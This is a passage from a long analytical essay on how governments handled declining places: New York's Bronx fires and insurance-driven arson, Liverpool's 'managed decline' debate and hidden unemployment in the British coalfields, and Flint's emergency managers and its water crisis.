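In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood blames misplaced trust in numbers. He focuses on John O'Hagan, a reforming fire chief who believed in statistics and needed to save money, and whose models seemed to show that he could do so safely. But according to *The Fires Next Time*, a review of Flood's book in *New Politics*, the busiest companies were in poor neighbourhoods, and the least busy were in comfortable parts of Queens and Staten Island and near the homes of council members. The review adds that O'Hagan told RAND to redesign its models to compare companies in poor areas only with each other.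 If so, he had decided where to make cuts before consulting the model, which weakens Flood's explanation. The reviewer also objects that Flood leaves out racism, since the city cut where Black and Latino residents had little power to resist.

Ansfield attributes the fires to insurance. After the riots of the 1960s, insurers withdrew from many city neighbourhoods. In 1968 Congress authorized FAIR plans (Fair Access to Insurance Requirements), which covered owners who could not get ordinary insurance. These policies often valued a building far above its market price, so a landlord could make more money from a fire than from a sale. Metropolitics recounts the case of Carmine Lanni, who bought a Bronx building for $5,000 and held a policy worth more than 50 times as much. In 1976 he hired a handyman to burn it with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job.

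Ansfield's best evidence is that public housing in the Bronx hardly burned, although it had the same fire department as the buildings that did. The thousands of homes that the city took over from landlords who owed taxes hardly burned either. Public housing is weak evidence by itself, because its large modern blocks resist fire better than old tenements. The buildings taken from landlords are a fairer comparison, although the city acquired many of them in the late 1970s, when the fires were already declining.

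Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *The Bronx Is Burning*, tested the insurance explanation in 26 large American cities. They used old city directories to find neighbourhoods that private insurers had left between 1940 and 1967, where owners were most likely to turn to FAIR plans. They compared how housing changed after 1968 in these neighbourhoods and elsewhere in the same city, and found a larger gap in states that adopted FAIR plans early than in states that did not. They estimated that the plans led to the loss of an average of 313 pre-war homes per census tract in the affected neighbourhoods by 1990, about 30% of their 1950 housing. New York's fire company closings cannot explain a pattern across so many cities. But the study measures lost housing, which includes buildings that owners neglected, and only 4% of its neighbourhoods had lost insurers and were in states without early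 plans. A federal report in 1978 had found no conclusive evidence that the plans encouraged arson.

Sources disagree most sharply about how many fires were arson. Casari gives a figure of 7%, and Flood also considers arson by landlords a small minority of fires. Metropolitics cites 13,752 verified arsons in New York buildings in 1976 alone. That would be roughly a quarter of the city's building fires, since a chart in Wallace's 1988 paper shows no year with more than about 57,000. The figures may cover different years, and not every arsonist was a landlord. Arson could have caused a minority of fires and still done much of the damage. Temple University (2025), where Ansfield teaches, describes the landlords' fires as the most destructive.

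The way the fires ended also helps to distinguish between the explanations. Wallace argued that they declined after 1976 because the most overcrowded housing had already burned. He warned in 1988 that a new wave was likely in the north-west Bronx, upper Manhattan and parts of Brooklyn, because overcrowding was returning and the city had never restored most of the fire service. No comparable wave came. This fits better with Ansfield's account, in which the fires declined after tenants' groups pushed officials to set up arson task forces and insurers stopped overvaluing buildings. Insurance probably explains why so many buildings caught fire, and the weaker fire service probably meant that more of them were lost. The case that anyone planned the result is weaker, but officials could see the damage and kept closing companies for several years.

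### What happened to people's health

Wallace also argued in the 1988 paper that the fires had scattered people who injected drugs, and HIV with them, across the Bronx, and had broken up the social networks that health workers needed to reach them. Across the borough's school districts, the number of pupils transferring out correlated at 0.86 with the hours that fire engines spent at fires in occupied buildings. Wallace's maps of 62 small health areas showed that drug overdose deaths were clustered in the South-Central Bronx in 1970–73 but had spread across much of the borough by 1978–82. Of the nine areas with the most drug deaths in the later period, five were also among the nine with the most AIDS deaths in 1980–85. Chance alone would produce an overlap of one or two.

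The maps are good evidence that AIDS followed injected drug use and that many families left the burning areas, but much weaker evidence that the fires caused the spread. Wallace compared areas rather than individuals, so the paper cannot show whether the people who died had lost their homes to fire. It also counts deaths without adjusting for population, so an area that emptied would drop down the list even if its remaining residents were dying at the same rate. Drug use might have spread without the fires, and Wallace had no similar borough without closings to compare. *Urban desertification, public health and public order* (Wallace, 1990) later extended the argument to murder, suicide and low birth weight in the Bronx.

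### Rebuilding

The control period ended in 1986. By then the city had met the law's main tests, which included balancing its budget for three years and being able to sell its own bonds again. That year Koch launched a ten-year, $5 billion plan to build or repair about 250,000 homes. The city borrowed most of the money. Many of the homes were in buildings the city had taken from landlords who had stopped paying property tax, and the South Bronx received a large share.

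Neighbourhood organizations did much of the work. Some, such as the Mid-Bronx Desperadoes, had formed in the 1970s, when their members were fighting the fires and abandonment. Ansfield credits them with achievements but notes that some of their tenants later accused them of being little better than the landlords they had replaced.

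## Liverpool and the British coalfields: advice to let a city decline, and benefits in place of work

In 1981 Geoffrey Howe, Britain's finance minister, advised the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, to keep open the option of letting Liverpool decline. Unlike Durham's planners, who had published their list of villages, Howe wrote privately, and the public learned of his advice only when the National Archives released the papers 30 years later. Thatcher did not follow the advice, although Liverpool got less than the minister she sent there had asked for. In the following years the state closed most of Britain's coal mines. Many men in the mining areas went onto sickness benefits, which gave them an income and kept them out of the unemployment figures.

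### Howe's letter

Liverpool grew rich as an Atlantic port. After the Second World War trade shifted towards ports nearer Europe, container ships needed far fewer dockers, and in the late 1970s several large factories closed. The city's population fell from about 745,000 in 1961 to about 510,000 in 1981. On 3 July 1981 riots began in Toxteth, an inner-city district with a long-established Black community, after police arrested a local man, Leroy Cooper. The riots lasted eight days, about 460 police officers were injured and the district lost more than 70 buildings, according to BBC News' *Toxteth riots*.

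Howe opposed heavy spending in response to the riots. In the letter quoted in BBC News' *Thatcher urged 'let Liverpool decline' after 1981 riots*, he feared that Merseyside, the county around Liverpool, would be the hardest area to revive, and that money spent there might leave nothing for more promising places such as the West Midlands. He advised Thatcher to keep "the option of managed decline" in mind, but warned her that "this is not a term for use, even privately".

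Howe's argument is close to Roger Starr's in New York, since both wanted to spend scarce money where it would do the most good. But Starr at least proposed to keep good services in some neighbourhoods of the same city. Howe was comparing whole regions, and in his letter, as the BBC quotes it, he does not mention the half a million people in Liverpool, many of whom would need support from the same national budget wherever the government invested.

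Michael Heseltine, the environment secretary, whose department dealt with housing and local government, argued the opposite. He wanted £100 million a year for Merseyside and the power to make decisions on the spot, and he told Thatcher that without extra money the government's commitment would not be credible. John Hoskyns, who led Thatcher's policy unit, replied that a minister sent to Liverpool would have to be seen spending, and that the money would probably be wasted because nobody in government knew how to solve the underlying problem.

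Thatcher sent Heseltine as "minister for Merseyside" but did not give him his budget. When ministers met in September, the Treasury said it could not fix a sum without seeing exactly how he would spend it. Alton, then a Liverpool MP, confirms that the £100 million never came. Thatcher had visited the city ten days after the riots began and met local young people. Wally Brown, a community leader who was there, told the Liverpool Post (*Michael Heseltine saved Liverpool, didn't he*) that "she wasn't listening". Heseltine titled his report to the cabinet "It Took a Riot".

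When the papers came out in 2011, Howe denied that he had wanted the city to decline. He told the BBC that he was only warning against depriving other areas, and that any decline should be managed until the government could reverse it. But in a radio interview reported in The Independent's *Howe on defensive over suggestion he wanted to abandon Liverpool*, he said he did not recall how the argument had got into the discussion. His denial is partly fair, because the letter does not recommend abandoning Liverpool. But the letter does treat abandonment as a serious option, and the warning about the phrase shows that Howe had thought about how people would take it.

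Heseltine insisted that the idea never gained any support, because he was the minister responsible for the city and would not have allowed it. A separate article in The Independent treated the letters as evidence of a long-standing hostility to Merseyside that led to the government's clash with the city's council in 1985. But Howe's reasons were financial, and the left-wing council that fought the government did not take office until 1983. The papers are good evidence that senior ministers doubted the city was worth the money, but much weaker evidence that they planned to punish it.

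### Who ran Liverpool

Some money did come, mostly through bodies that local voters did not choose. In March 1981, before the riots, the government created the Merseyside Development Corporation to rebuild the derelict docks. Ministers appointed its board, and it took over planning powers in the docks from the elected councils. It restored the Albert Dock and helped turn polluted land by the river into a garden festival site in 1984. Howe and Heseltine also introduced enterprise zones, where firms paid less tax and faced simpler planning rules. From 1994 the European Union gave Merseyside its highest level of regional aid, because income per person there was below 75% of the European average.

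In 1986 Parliament abolished Merseyside County Council, along with the Greater London Council and five other metropolitan county councils. Labour controlled all seven, and Thatcher's Conservative government considered them wasteful. Their work passed to the smaller borough councils and to joint boards of borough councillors. Merseyside's voters no longer elected a council for the whole county, though since 2017 they have elected a mayor for the wider city region.

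Liverpool City Council, one of those boroughs, was meanwhile in open conflict with ministers. Labour won control in 1983, and Militant, a Trotskyist group inside the party, strongly influenced the new council. The council built thousands of homes and accused the government of stealing £30 million in grants. In 1985 it delayed setting its rates, the local property tax of the time, for more than two months, and then set them too low to cover its spending. The district auditor, who checked the council's accounts, held the councillors personally liable for the £106,103 that the delay had cost. In 1987 the country's highest court rejected their appeal, and 47 of them lost their seats and could not stand again for five years. Labour still won the city election that May.

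Ministers took over parts of Liverpool City Council in 2021, after an inspection found that it was failing its legal duty to provide best value. According to Local Government Lawyer's *City council handed back key functions* (2024), five commissioners could exercise the council's powers over regeneration, highways, finance and property, and they returned some of these in March 2024. The UK government's *Liverpool City Council letter to council leader* (2024) explains that ministers had not announced what would happen next when a general election was called, so the rest of the intervention ended when the commissioners' appointments expired on 9 June. The council then set up its own improvement board, which closed in early 2025 after reporting "significant and substantial improvement", according to Liverpool Express' *Council welcomes praise over successful conclusion to government intervention*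 (2025).

Only the development corporation was a direct response to the city's economic decline. Parliament abolished the county council as part of a national reorganization, the courts removed the councillors for breaking the law, and the government sent the commissioners because of bad management. Still, over 40 years Liverpool's voters lost control of the docks, then the county and then some of the council's main functions, each time through a decision by the government or Parliament. The city's population fell to about 440,000 in 2001 and recovered to about 486,000 by 2021.

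### Why unemployment did not rise in the coalfields

Britain's coal mines had been state-owned since 1947. In 1984 the coal board announced a new round of closures, and most miners went on strike for a year but failed to stop them. The industry had employed 237,000 people in 1980 (Fothergill, Gore and Leather, *The State of the Coalfields 2024*). By 1992 two thirds of those employed just before the strike no longer worked in the industry, and the last large deep mine closed in 2015.

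By the early 1990s most of the pits had shut, yet the number of people claiming unemployment benefit in the coalfields was no higher than when they were open. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill (1996), two researchers at Sheffield Hallam University, tried to explain this in *Labour market adjustment in areas of chronic industrial decline*. They drew up what they called labour market accounts, mainly from the national censuses. For the men of working age in an area, the accounts must balance between one census and the next:

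*jobs lost + natural growth in the number of men = men who moved away + extra men commuting out + new local jobs + rise in unemployment + rise in inactivity*

Inactivity here means neither having a job nor looking for one. In an invented village with 1,000 working-age men, the pit closes and 300 lose their jobs. If 90 move away, 50 find work in other towns and 60 get new jobs locally, 100 are still out of work. If unemployment has not risen, they must all have become inactive.

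The coalfields followed much the same pattern. Between 1981 and 1991, a net total of about one in 11 working-age men left the English and Welsh coalfields, and one in nine left the pit villages, according to Times Higher Education. But the biggest response was a rise in the number of men who were neither working nor looking for work. The census classed most of them as "permanently sick", and in practice they were living on incapacity benefits, which the state pays to people whose health limits their ability to work.

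*The impact on welfare and public finances of job loss* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2017) brings together this work and the studies that followed it. A decade after the first study, more new jobs had arrived, but inactivity was still the main response to job loss. In 2008 the English and Welsh coalfields had 150,000 more inactive men than in the early 1980s, although many former miners had by then reached pension age. Younger men, and later women, had replaced them on benefits. Where jobs are scarce, employers can choose the fit and healthy, so people with bad backs or depression, who might have kept a job in a town with more jobs, end up out of work.

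The coalfields were an early case of a much wider rise in incapacity claims. Across Britain, the number of people on incapacity benefits rose from about 750,000 in 1979 to about 2.5 million by the early 2000s, while the number on unemployment benefit fell from three million to under one million. In February 2016, 18 of the 20 districts with the highest incapacity claim rates were in older industrial areas. In Liverpool, 10.8% of working-age adults were claiming.

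### How many were really unemployed

Beatty and Fothergill call some of these claimants the hidden unemployed, meaning people who could have been expected to work if their area had enough jobs. To estimate their number, they start with the rate of incapacity claims in parts of Britain with close to full employment. They raise that rate to allow for the poorer underlying health of the old industrial areas, and count claimants above it as hidden unemployed.

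In September 2023, 11.3% of working-age adults in the coalfields claimed incapacity benefits, compared with 5.8% in prosperous South East England. The gap of 5.5 percentage points is roughly 195,000 people. Any part of it that comes from worse health is not hidden unemployment, so estimates of hidden unemployment depend heavily on the adjustment for health. For Britain as a whole, the Sheffield Hallam team estimated about a million hidden unemployed in 1997, 900,000 in 2012 and 790,000 in 2022.

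Their strongest argument against a purely medical explanation is the timing. Many more people did work that damaged their health when the mines and steelworks were open, but far fewer claimed benefits then than after the jobs went. Most of the hidden unemployed have a real illness or disability and have given up on finding suitable work, so the timing doesn't mean that people were pretending. Losing a job can also make people ill.

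Another possibility is that the benefits themselves drew people out of work. Beatty and Fothergill reply that the same rules applied in Surrey as in south Wales, with very different results. Their reply is good but incomplete, because a flat national benefit is worth more relative to wages where wages are low. The benefits probably made it easier to stop looking for work, but they would not have drawn so many people out of work if the jobs had still been there.

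### Generosity or concealment

The arrangement could be fairly generous for a miner in his fifties, who might have redundancy pay, an early pension and a benefit that did not require him to look for work. Miners' children got much less from it. Beatty and Fothergill point out that this younger generation could not stay on unemployment benefit for long, so they had to take what work there was, often in call centres and warehouses.

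In 2016–17 the basic payment to incapacity claimants was a modest £102 or £109 a week, depending on how ill an official assessment judged them to be, while an unemployed person got £73. Many claimants also received help with rent, children or the costs of disability. Altogether the state spent almost £34 billion a year on working-age incapacity claimants, or about £13,500 each. Beatty and Fothergill attribute £10–14 billion of this to the loss of industrial jobs. Adding the costs of higher unemployment, lower tax receipts and top-ups to low wages, they put the total cost of those losses at more than £20 billion a year, though they admit that the figure for top-ups, about £10 billion, is speculative.

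These sums weaken Howe's argument about Liverpool, because the Treasury still had to pay for the city after refusing to invest in it. If Liverpool's claimants, about 36,000 people in 2016, cost the national average, they cost nearly £500 million a year. Heseltine's £100 million would have been worth about £350 million by then. The comparison is rough, since some of these people would have claimed in any case and nobody knows how many jobs his budget would have created.

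The benefits also hid unemployment, whether or not anyone intended them to. In 2003 the Treasury was writing about a return to full employment, which Beatty and Fothergill consider quite misleading. If the unemployment figures had included people on incapacity benefits, ministers would probably have faced more pressure to bring jobs to these areas. But the benefits were probably not a deliberate disguise, because the censuses and benefit records were public and governments tried to reduce the number of claimants from 1995 onwards. More likely, the rules were humane and happened to spare governments an embarrassing unemployment figure, so few people in power had a reason to look closely until the cost of the benefits became a problem.

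### The cuts after 2008

In 2008 the Labour government began to replace incapacity benefits with Employment and Support Allowance, which had a stricter medical test. After 2010 the Conservative-led coalition cut many benefits to reduce the national deficit. From 2012 some claimants lost the allowance after a year if their household had other income. The government argued that lower benefits would encourage people to find work.

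The incapacity reforms saved far less than planned. *Welfare reform in the UK 2010-16* (Beatty and Fothergill, 2017) reports that changes forecast to take £4.35 billion a year from claimants had taken about £650 million by March 2016, and that the number of claimants had fallen by only about 100,000. After much criticism, the government had revised the medical test several times, and assessors placed far more people than expected in the group with the most serious conditions, who kept their full payments. The original forecast may also have been wrong.

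Other cuts did take effect, mainly to tax credits (top-ups for low-paid workers and families), child benefit and the yearly increases in most benefits. By March 2016 claimants were losing £14.5 billion a year in total. Pensioners lost almost nothing, because the government had exempted them. The table shows the average loss per working-age adult in selected districts, including those who claimed nothing.

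| District | Loss per working-age adult, per year |
|---|---|
| Blackpool, a seaside resort in north-west England | £720 |
| Westminster, central London | £680 |
| Knowsley, next to Liverpool | £560 |
| Middlesbrough, a former steel town | £550 |
| Glasgow | £410 |
| Cambridge | £190 |

Westminster is high on the list because its rents are high and the government also limited help with housing costs. Elsewhere the losses mostly followed the number of claimants. In the mining valleys of south Wales, the incapacity reforms had weak results, which reduced the expected loss by around £200 per adult. With further cuts on the way, Beatty and Fothergill expected the total to reach almost £27 billion a year by 2020–21, with losses of more than £1,000 per working-age adult in Middlesbrough and £920 in Merthyr Tydfil, a former mining and iron town in south Wales.

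The welfare cuts have been described as punishment for places that had already lost their industry. But the rules were the same everywhere, and *Welfare reform in the UK 2010-16* suggests that ministers never gave much thought to how the cuts would fall on different places. In the poorest areas, the losses were probably often larger than what the government spent on reviving the local economy.

Beatty and Fothergill also tested whether the cuts had moved people into work by comparing the 32 council areas of Scotland. If the cuts had done so, employment should have grown most where people lost most money. Unemployment claims did fall further in the hardest-hit areas, such as Glasgow, but the same areas had also seen the largest falls in the recoveries of 1993–96 and 1998–2004, long before the cuts. Incapacity claims fell no further in the hardest-hit areas, and the number of jobs grew no faster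 there. The sample is small, and the incapacity changes took so little from most claimants that the test is weak evidence of what a much harsher cut would do.

Later governments kept trying to cut sickness and disability benefits. From 2017, new claimants whom assessors judged able to prepare for work received no more than the unemployed. In 2025 a Labour government proposed large cuts to disability benefits, and more than 100 of its own MPs threatened to vote against them. Ministers dropped the planned cuts to disability payments, but from April 2026 they still halved the extra amount that most new claimants receive for being too ill to work. Parliament protected existing claimants more than future ones.

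### The coalfields now

About 5.7 million people live in Britain's former coalfields. *The State of the Coalfields 2024* reports that these areas gained 220,000 jobs between 2012 and 2022, although perhaps 40,000 to 50,000 of those came from a change in tax rules that turned some self-employed people into employees. Warehouses now employ about 176,000 people there, almost as many as the coal industry did just before the strike. Much of this work is low-paid, and many employers have filled the jobs with young migrants. The coalfields still have only 57 jobs for every 100 residents of working age, compared with 75 nationally.

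Unemployment in the coalfields was 3.7% in 2023, slightly below the national average. But 590,000 people, or one in six adults of working age, were on out-of-work benefits, and just over 400,000 of them claimed incapacity benefits. Including the hidden unemployed, Fothergill and colleagues put the 2022 rate at 7.3% of all working-age adults, compared with 5.8% nationally. Almost all the miners who lost their jobs have now retired or died, so most of these claimants never worked in a pit.

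Some villages have worse figures than the averages. In Maerdy, at the head of a valley in south Wales, 38% of working-age adults were on out-of-work benefits, and in Easington, on the Durham coast, 27% were. In Aylesham, a pit village in Kent, the rate was 14%, close to the national average, and a higher share of people were in work than in England and Wales as a whole. Aylesham had some well-run local projects, but its old colliery site is still derelict. Fothergill and colleagues think its main advantage was that the Kent coalfield was small, so people who lost their jobs could find others in nearby towns. The towns near Easington and Maerdy had lost their pits as well.

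## Flint: unelected managers and the water supply

From November 2011 to April 2015, state-appointed emergency managers held all the powers of the mayor and council in Flint, Michigan, a city of about 100,000 people. The government commissioners in Liverpool had taken over only some of the council's functions. In 2014 Flint's managers changed the city's water supply to save money. The new water corroded the pipes, and for about a year and a half residents received water that could contain lead. The council voted in March 2015 to go back to the old supply, but the emergency manager refused.

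### The law that voters rejected

Michigan passed its first law on insolvent local governments in 1988. In 2011, soon after Rick Snyder, a Republican, became governor, the legislature greatly expanded the powers of state appointees in Public Act 4. Opponents collected signatures for a statewide vote. The petition, from the campaign group Stand up For Democracy, listed the appointees' powers to end contracts, refuse to bargain with unions and, with the governor's approval, sell public assets or dissolve a city. Voters rejected the act on 6 November 2012.

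The state Senate passed a replacement bill 37 days later (Michigan Legislature, *SB-0865*, 2012). Snyder signed it that month as Public Act 436, and it took effect in March 2013 (Scorsone, *Frequently Asked Questions About the New Michigan Local Financial Emergency Law*, 2013). ProPublica reports that the new law largely mirrored the old one, although it gave cities a choice of procedures. It also included about $5.8 million for the state treasury to run the system and pay the managers. Because the law appropriated money, opponents could not put it to another referendum.

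Under the Michigan Legislature's *Local Financial Stability and Choice Act* (2012), the state treasurer can review a city's finances if, for example, the city misses a pension payment, pays its workers a week late or has a credit rating of BBB or lower. BBB is an investment-grade rating, so the treasurer can review a city that lenders consider fairly safe. The treasurer can also start a review based on any other facts that, in the treasurer's "sole discretion", suggest financial stress.

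If a state board agrees that the city is probably in financial trouble, the governor appoints a review team and then decides whether there is a financial emergency. The council can appeal if two thirds of its members agree, but a court can overturn the decision only if it is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence. The council then has seven days to choose between an agreement with the state, an emergency manager, mediation with the city's creditors, and bankruptcy, which requires the governor's approval.

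According to the Michigan Legislature's official summary, *Local Gov't Financial Emergency* (2014), a manager controls the budget, can reject or rewrite contracts (including union agreements) and can sell the city's assets. The mayor and council members lose their pay unless the manager restores it. The council can propose alternatives to some of the manager's decisions, but the state makes the final decision. After 18 months, the elected government can vote to end the arrangement. Unlike New York's control board, a manager also decides which services to cut.

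### Why Flint had a manager

General Motors began in Flint and later moved much of its work elsewhere. TriplePundit (2016), a business news site, links the lost jobs to higher unemployment and crime. About 40% of the city's residents lived in poverty by the time of the water crisis. Flint's old water system was the kind of fixed cost that drives a fiscal spiral. As the number of customers fell, those who remained paid some of the highest rates in the state.

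In November 2011 a state review team found that Flint had run up deficits of $25.7 million, and Snyder appointed a manager. Four people held the job over the next three and a half years. Peter Hammer, a law professor at Wayne State University in Detroit, argues in Fortune's *How Michigan's Bureaucrats Created the Flint Water Crisis* that cities like Flint had structural deficits that almost nobody could have solved.

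### The switch to the river

Since the 1960s Flint had bought treated water from Detroit, which drew it from Lake Huron. The price kept rising, and in November 2012 the manager at the time, Ed Kurtz, told the state treasurer that Detroit's charges would reach $23 million a year by 2020. Kurtz wanted Flint to join the Karegnondi Water Authority, a group of local governments that planned its own pipeline from the lake. Flint's council endorsed the pipeline in March 2013 with one member opposed. The council's vote had no legal force, and the treasurer made the final decision.

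Detroit responded by giving Flint a year's notice, but the pipeline would not be ready until late 2016. The managers decided to fill the gap with water from the Flint River, which the city's treatment plant had used only as an emergency backup. The task force that Snyder later appointed concluded in its *Final Report* (Davis, Kolb and colleagues, 2016) that emergency managers, not elected officials, made this decision. The council had voted for a pipeline that would carry lake water. According to a 2016 court brief by community groups suing the state, Detroit offered to negotiate a short-term contract, but the manager declined.

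Officials were warned before the plant began supplying river water. Bebow (2016), a timeline compiled from about 1,000 pages of public records for Michigan's Bridge magazine, quotes a March 2013 email in which a state water regulator warned that using the river continuously would expose people to more microbes and to more of the carcinogens that form when a plant disinfects water. In April 2014 Michael Glasgow, who worked at Flint's treatment plant, told regulators that he needed time to train staff. If the plant started sending out water within the next couple of weeks, he wrote, "it will be against my direction". It started eight days later, on 25 April. The mayor, Dayne Walling, called the river water "regular, good, pure drinking water".

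Detroit had treated its water with chemicals that help a protective film form inside pipes, so that less lead gets into the water. Flint had about 12,000 lead service lines, the pipes that connect homes to the water main. River water was much more corrosive than lake water, and Flint's plant added no corrosion treatment. Federal rules required treatment, but Michigan's Department of Environmental Quality, which enforced those rules, misread them and told the city to test tap water for lead over two six-month periods instead. The city's tests understated the problem because officials told residents to run their taps for five minutes the night before taking a sample.

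### General Motors leaves and the council tries to follow

Residents began complaining within weeks that the water was discolored, smelled bad and gave them rashes. That summer the city issued three notices in 22 days telling people to boil their water after tests found bacteria, according to the Star Tribune's *Key dates in the Flint water crisis* (2016). The city added more chlorine, and disinfection by-products later rose above the federal limit. Officials kept saying the water was safe.

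In October 2014 General Motors announced that its engine plant would stop using Flint's water because it might corrode parts. The plant switched to lake water from neighbouring Flint Township. Residents could buy bottled water or move, but not choose another supplier. A state regulator told colleagues he had stressed to a reporter "the importance of not branding Flint's water as 'corrosive'" on the basis of a factory's requirements. Also in October, two of Snyder's senior aides warned about the water, and the task force found that staff in the governor's office had suggested returning to Detroit's water. Nobody acted on the suggestion, because of the cost and because regulators kept insisting that the water was safe.

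On 23 March 2015 the council voted by seven to one to "do all things necessary" to return to Detroit's water. Michigan Public (2015) reported that Josh Freeman, who cast the only vote against, said Detroit would charge Flint $850,000 a month before the city used any water. He feared that the city would have to raise rates by 30 or 40%. Gerald Ambrose, the fourth manager, refused to carry out the vote. In a statement published by the City of Flint (2015), he called it "incomprehensible" that the council would spend more than $12 million a year on water that was no safer than Flint's. By then, according to the court brief, the city's own tests had found high lead levels in some homes.

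In April Ambrose declared that the city had dealt with its financial emergency well enough for the manager to leave. On 29 April the city took an emergency loan from the state, and the terms barred it from returning to Detroit's water without the state's approval. A state-appointed board replaced the manager. Flint's elected officials were back in office, but they needed the board's approval for council resolutions and any contract over $75,000.

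People outside the government forced the change. In the summer of 2015, researchers from Virginia Tech helped residents test the water in 269 homes. A tenth of the homes had lead levels of at least 27 parts per billion, above the federal action threshold of 15. In September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a local paediatrician, published blood tests showing that lead levels in children had risen since the switch. State officials confirmed the results within days, the board allowed the city to change its budget, and Flint went back to Detroit's water on 16 October. The water was still unsafe because the protective film in the pipes had to re-form, and it did not meet federal standards again until late 2016.

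### Who was responsible

The task force interviewed more than 60 people but could not compel testimony. It gave the Department of Environmental Quality "primary responsibility" for the contamination. It also found that city staff were not ready to run the plant and that the federal Environmental Protection Agency was slow to act. The managers' role and the department's failures made the state accountable for what had happened. The governor had appointed the task force, so it had little reason to exaggerate the state's part.

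Journalists at Michigan Public (2015) argued after months of research that it should not have mattered who chose the river, because the lead problems might never have happened if the regulators and the city's engineers had required the treatment that other large cities use. They are probably right about the lead, since a council that relied on the same regulators could have made the same mistake. Flint's elected leaders had also welcomed the plan to leave Detroit's water system.

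The takeover did more harm after the switch. Residents complained, marched and persuaded their council, which would normally have been enough to change the policy or at least make it an election issue. The task force concluded that the manager system made it "extremely difficult" for citizens to alter or check decisions. A judge later dismissed criminal charges, including misconduct in office, against two managers. The council's vote was easier because its members did not have to find the $12 million. Still, their fears about the water were justified, despite Ambrose's confidence.

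### What the water did to people

Most of the attention has gone to lead, which can damage children's brains at any dose. Hanna-Attisha's team found that the share of Flint children with high blood lead (at least 5 micrograms per decilitre) roughly doubled, from 2.5% to 5%. A later study by Zahran and colleagues estimated that the average child's level rose by about 0.5 micrograms per decilitre, or a fifth, which is similar to the normal rise from winter to summer in Flint.

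*Did a Nocebo Effect Contribute to the Rise in Special Education Enrollment* (Roy, Petrie and colleagues, 2023) compares the rise in Flint children's lead levels with about 1.4 million blood tests from across Michigan. In 2014, the worst year of the crisis, 3.7% of tested children in Flint had high lead levels, compared with 3.5% across the state. Detroit, which had never left its lake water, had more than twice Flint's rate. Flint's own rate had been 5.4% in 2011, before the switch. Two of the researchers had helped to test homes in 2015, so they had no obvious interest in defending the state. But yearly figures can hide a short rise, and the increase in Flint came mainly between June and August 2014.

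Blood tests may also miss lead that babies took in from formula made with tap water, because lead leaves the blood quickly and doctors usually test children at ages one and two. *Flint Tooth Fairy (Flint Assessment of In-Utero and At-Risk Young)* (Cambri, Goldsworthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that collects baby teeth, which keep a record of earlier exposure. On present evidence, the average child's exposure was modest, but some children took in much more.

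The deaths came from Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia that people catch by breathing in water droplets containing *Legionella* bacteria. *Interactive Effects of Copper Pipe, Stagnation, Corrosion Control, and Disinfectant Residual* reports 91 cases and 12 deaths in Flint's county during the summers of 2014 and 2015. In the five years before the switch, the county had six to 13 cases a year and no deaths. The river water was warmer and lost more of the chlorine that keeps the bacteria down. In 2016 the task force said only that officials' management of the water "may have contributed" to the outbreaks, but the timing and the chemistry strongly suggest that it did.

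Most of the rise in children's blood lead came before the council voted, so even if the manager had agreed to return to Detroit's water in the spring of 2015, the switch would have prevented only part of it. The second outbreak of Legionnaires' disease came after the vote, and an earlier return might have prevented some of those cases, even though the pipes were already damaged.

### Schools and births

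*The Effects of the Flint water crisis on the educational outcomes* (Trejo, Yeomans-Maldonado and Jacob, 2024) studied children already at school. It compared Flint's school district after the switch with a "synthetic" Flint, a weighted mix of other Michigan districts whose earlier results had matched Flint's. Maths scores in Flint fell by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The number of pupils with special educational needs rose by 8%. The study found little or no effect on reading or attendance.

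Lead alone probably did not cause this. Based on earlier research, a rise of 0.5 micrograms should lower scores by about 0.017 standard deviations, an eighth of the fall in maths. Children in homes with lead pipes took in about 4.5 times as much lead a day as those in homes with copper pipes, but the two groups' school results changed in much the same way. Trejo and colleagues think the wider upheaval caused most of the harm, through stress, fear and the stigma of growing up in a "poisoned" city. They cannot tell from their data which of these mattered. They also could not study children who were babies during the crisis, the group most at risk from lead.

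Roy and colleagues propose a nocebo effect, in which people do worse because they expect to. Enrolment in special education rose sharply from 2015–16, when the crisis became national news, among pupils aged six and over but not among the youngest children. This is consistent with parents and teachers hearing that Flint's children were brain-damaged and looking for signs of it. But the study did not measure individual families' expectations. Flint also gained many new medical and educational services after the crisis, which could have identified children who already needed help.

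Trejo and colleagues review the evidence on births and call it mixed. One study found that fertility fell 12% in Flint compared with other Michigan cities, and another found that the rate of low birth weight rose by more than 15%. A third found no increase in lead levels among women of childbearing age, so lead may not explain either result. Surveys are more consistent, with residents reporting more anxiety, depression and poor sleep.

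Many residents still drink only bottled water. Governments and others have set aside more than $1.2 billion for relief, including settlement money, health care and new pipes. This is about a hundred times what Ambrose said a year of Detroit's water would cost, though part of it paid to replace lead pipes that were already a hazard before the switch.

### Which cities the state took over

Flint is mostly Black, as were many of the other cities that had managers. According to a lawsuit cited by ProPublica, 56% of Michigan's Black residents had lived under an emergency manager or another form of state oversight by 2017, compared with just under 3% of white residents. Much of the gap comes from Detroit, a mostly Black city that had more than 700,000 people when the state took it over. A court dismissed the suit, which argued that the law violated equal protection and voting rights.

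A city's finances might explain the pattern, since decades of job losses and white flight had left many Black cities poor. Hughes and Kopec (2022), in *Michigan's uneven and unequal approach to taking over municipal governments*, describe a test of this explanation that they carried out with Andrew Dick. They collected data on more than a hundred Michigan cities, 11 of which had come under emergency management since 1990. For each measure they took the 11 cities that ranked highest and counted how many of them the state had taken over. The University of Michigan gives the results as percentages, which convert to these counts:

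| Measure | Takeovers it identified, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Reliance on state money | 9 |
| Share of Black residents | 7 |
| Low household income | 6 |
| Combined score of financial distress | 5 |

Financial distress was the weakest predictor of a takeover, even though the law exists to deal with it. But there were so few takeovers that the gap between race and financial distress as predictors amounts to two cities. The test also does not separate the measures, which overlap because poor cities often have many Black residents and depend on state money. Reliance on state money may be a sign of financial trouble, since cities that depended on it lost most when Michigan cut its aid. The researchers leave open whether racial bias, a badly designed law or politics explains the pattern, but their results undermine the claim that takeovers follow automatically from a city's accounts.

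A search of news reports found rate increases, shut-offs for unpaid bills, privatization or similar changes to water services in six of the 11 cities while they had managers. It found none in ten other cities that were in similar financial trouble but had no managers. Reporters probably paid more attention to cities under managers, so the real difference may be smaller.

### The defence of managers, and the law in 2026

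The legislature justified the act in its text, arguing that if a city runs out of money, its residents lose essential services, and the state and other local governments may find it harder to borrow. Supporters add that an outsider who doesn't have to face voters can make necessary decisions that elected officials avoid. The state treasury calls the law a last resort.

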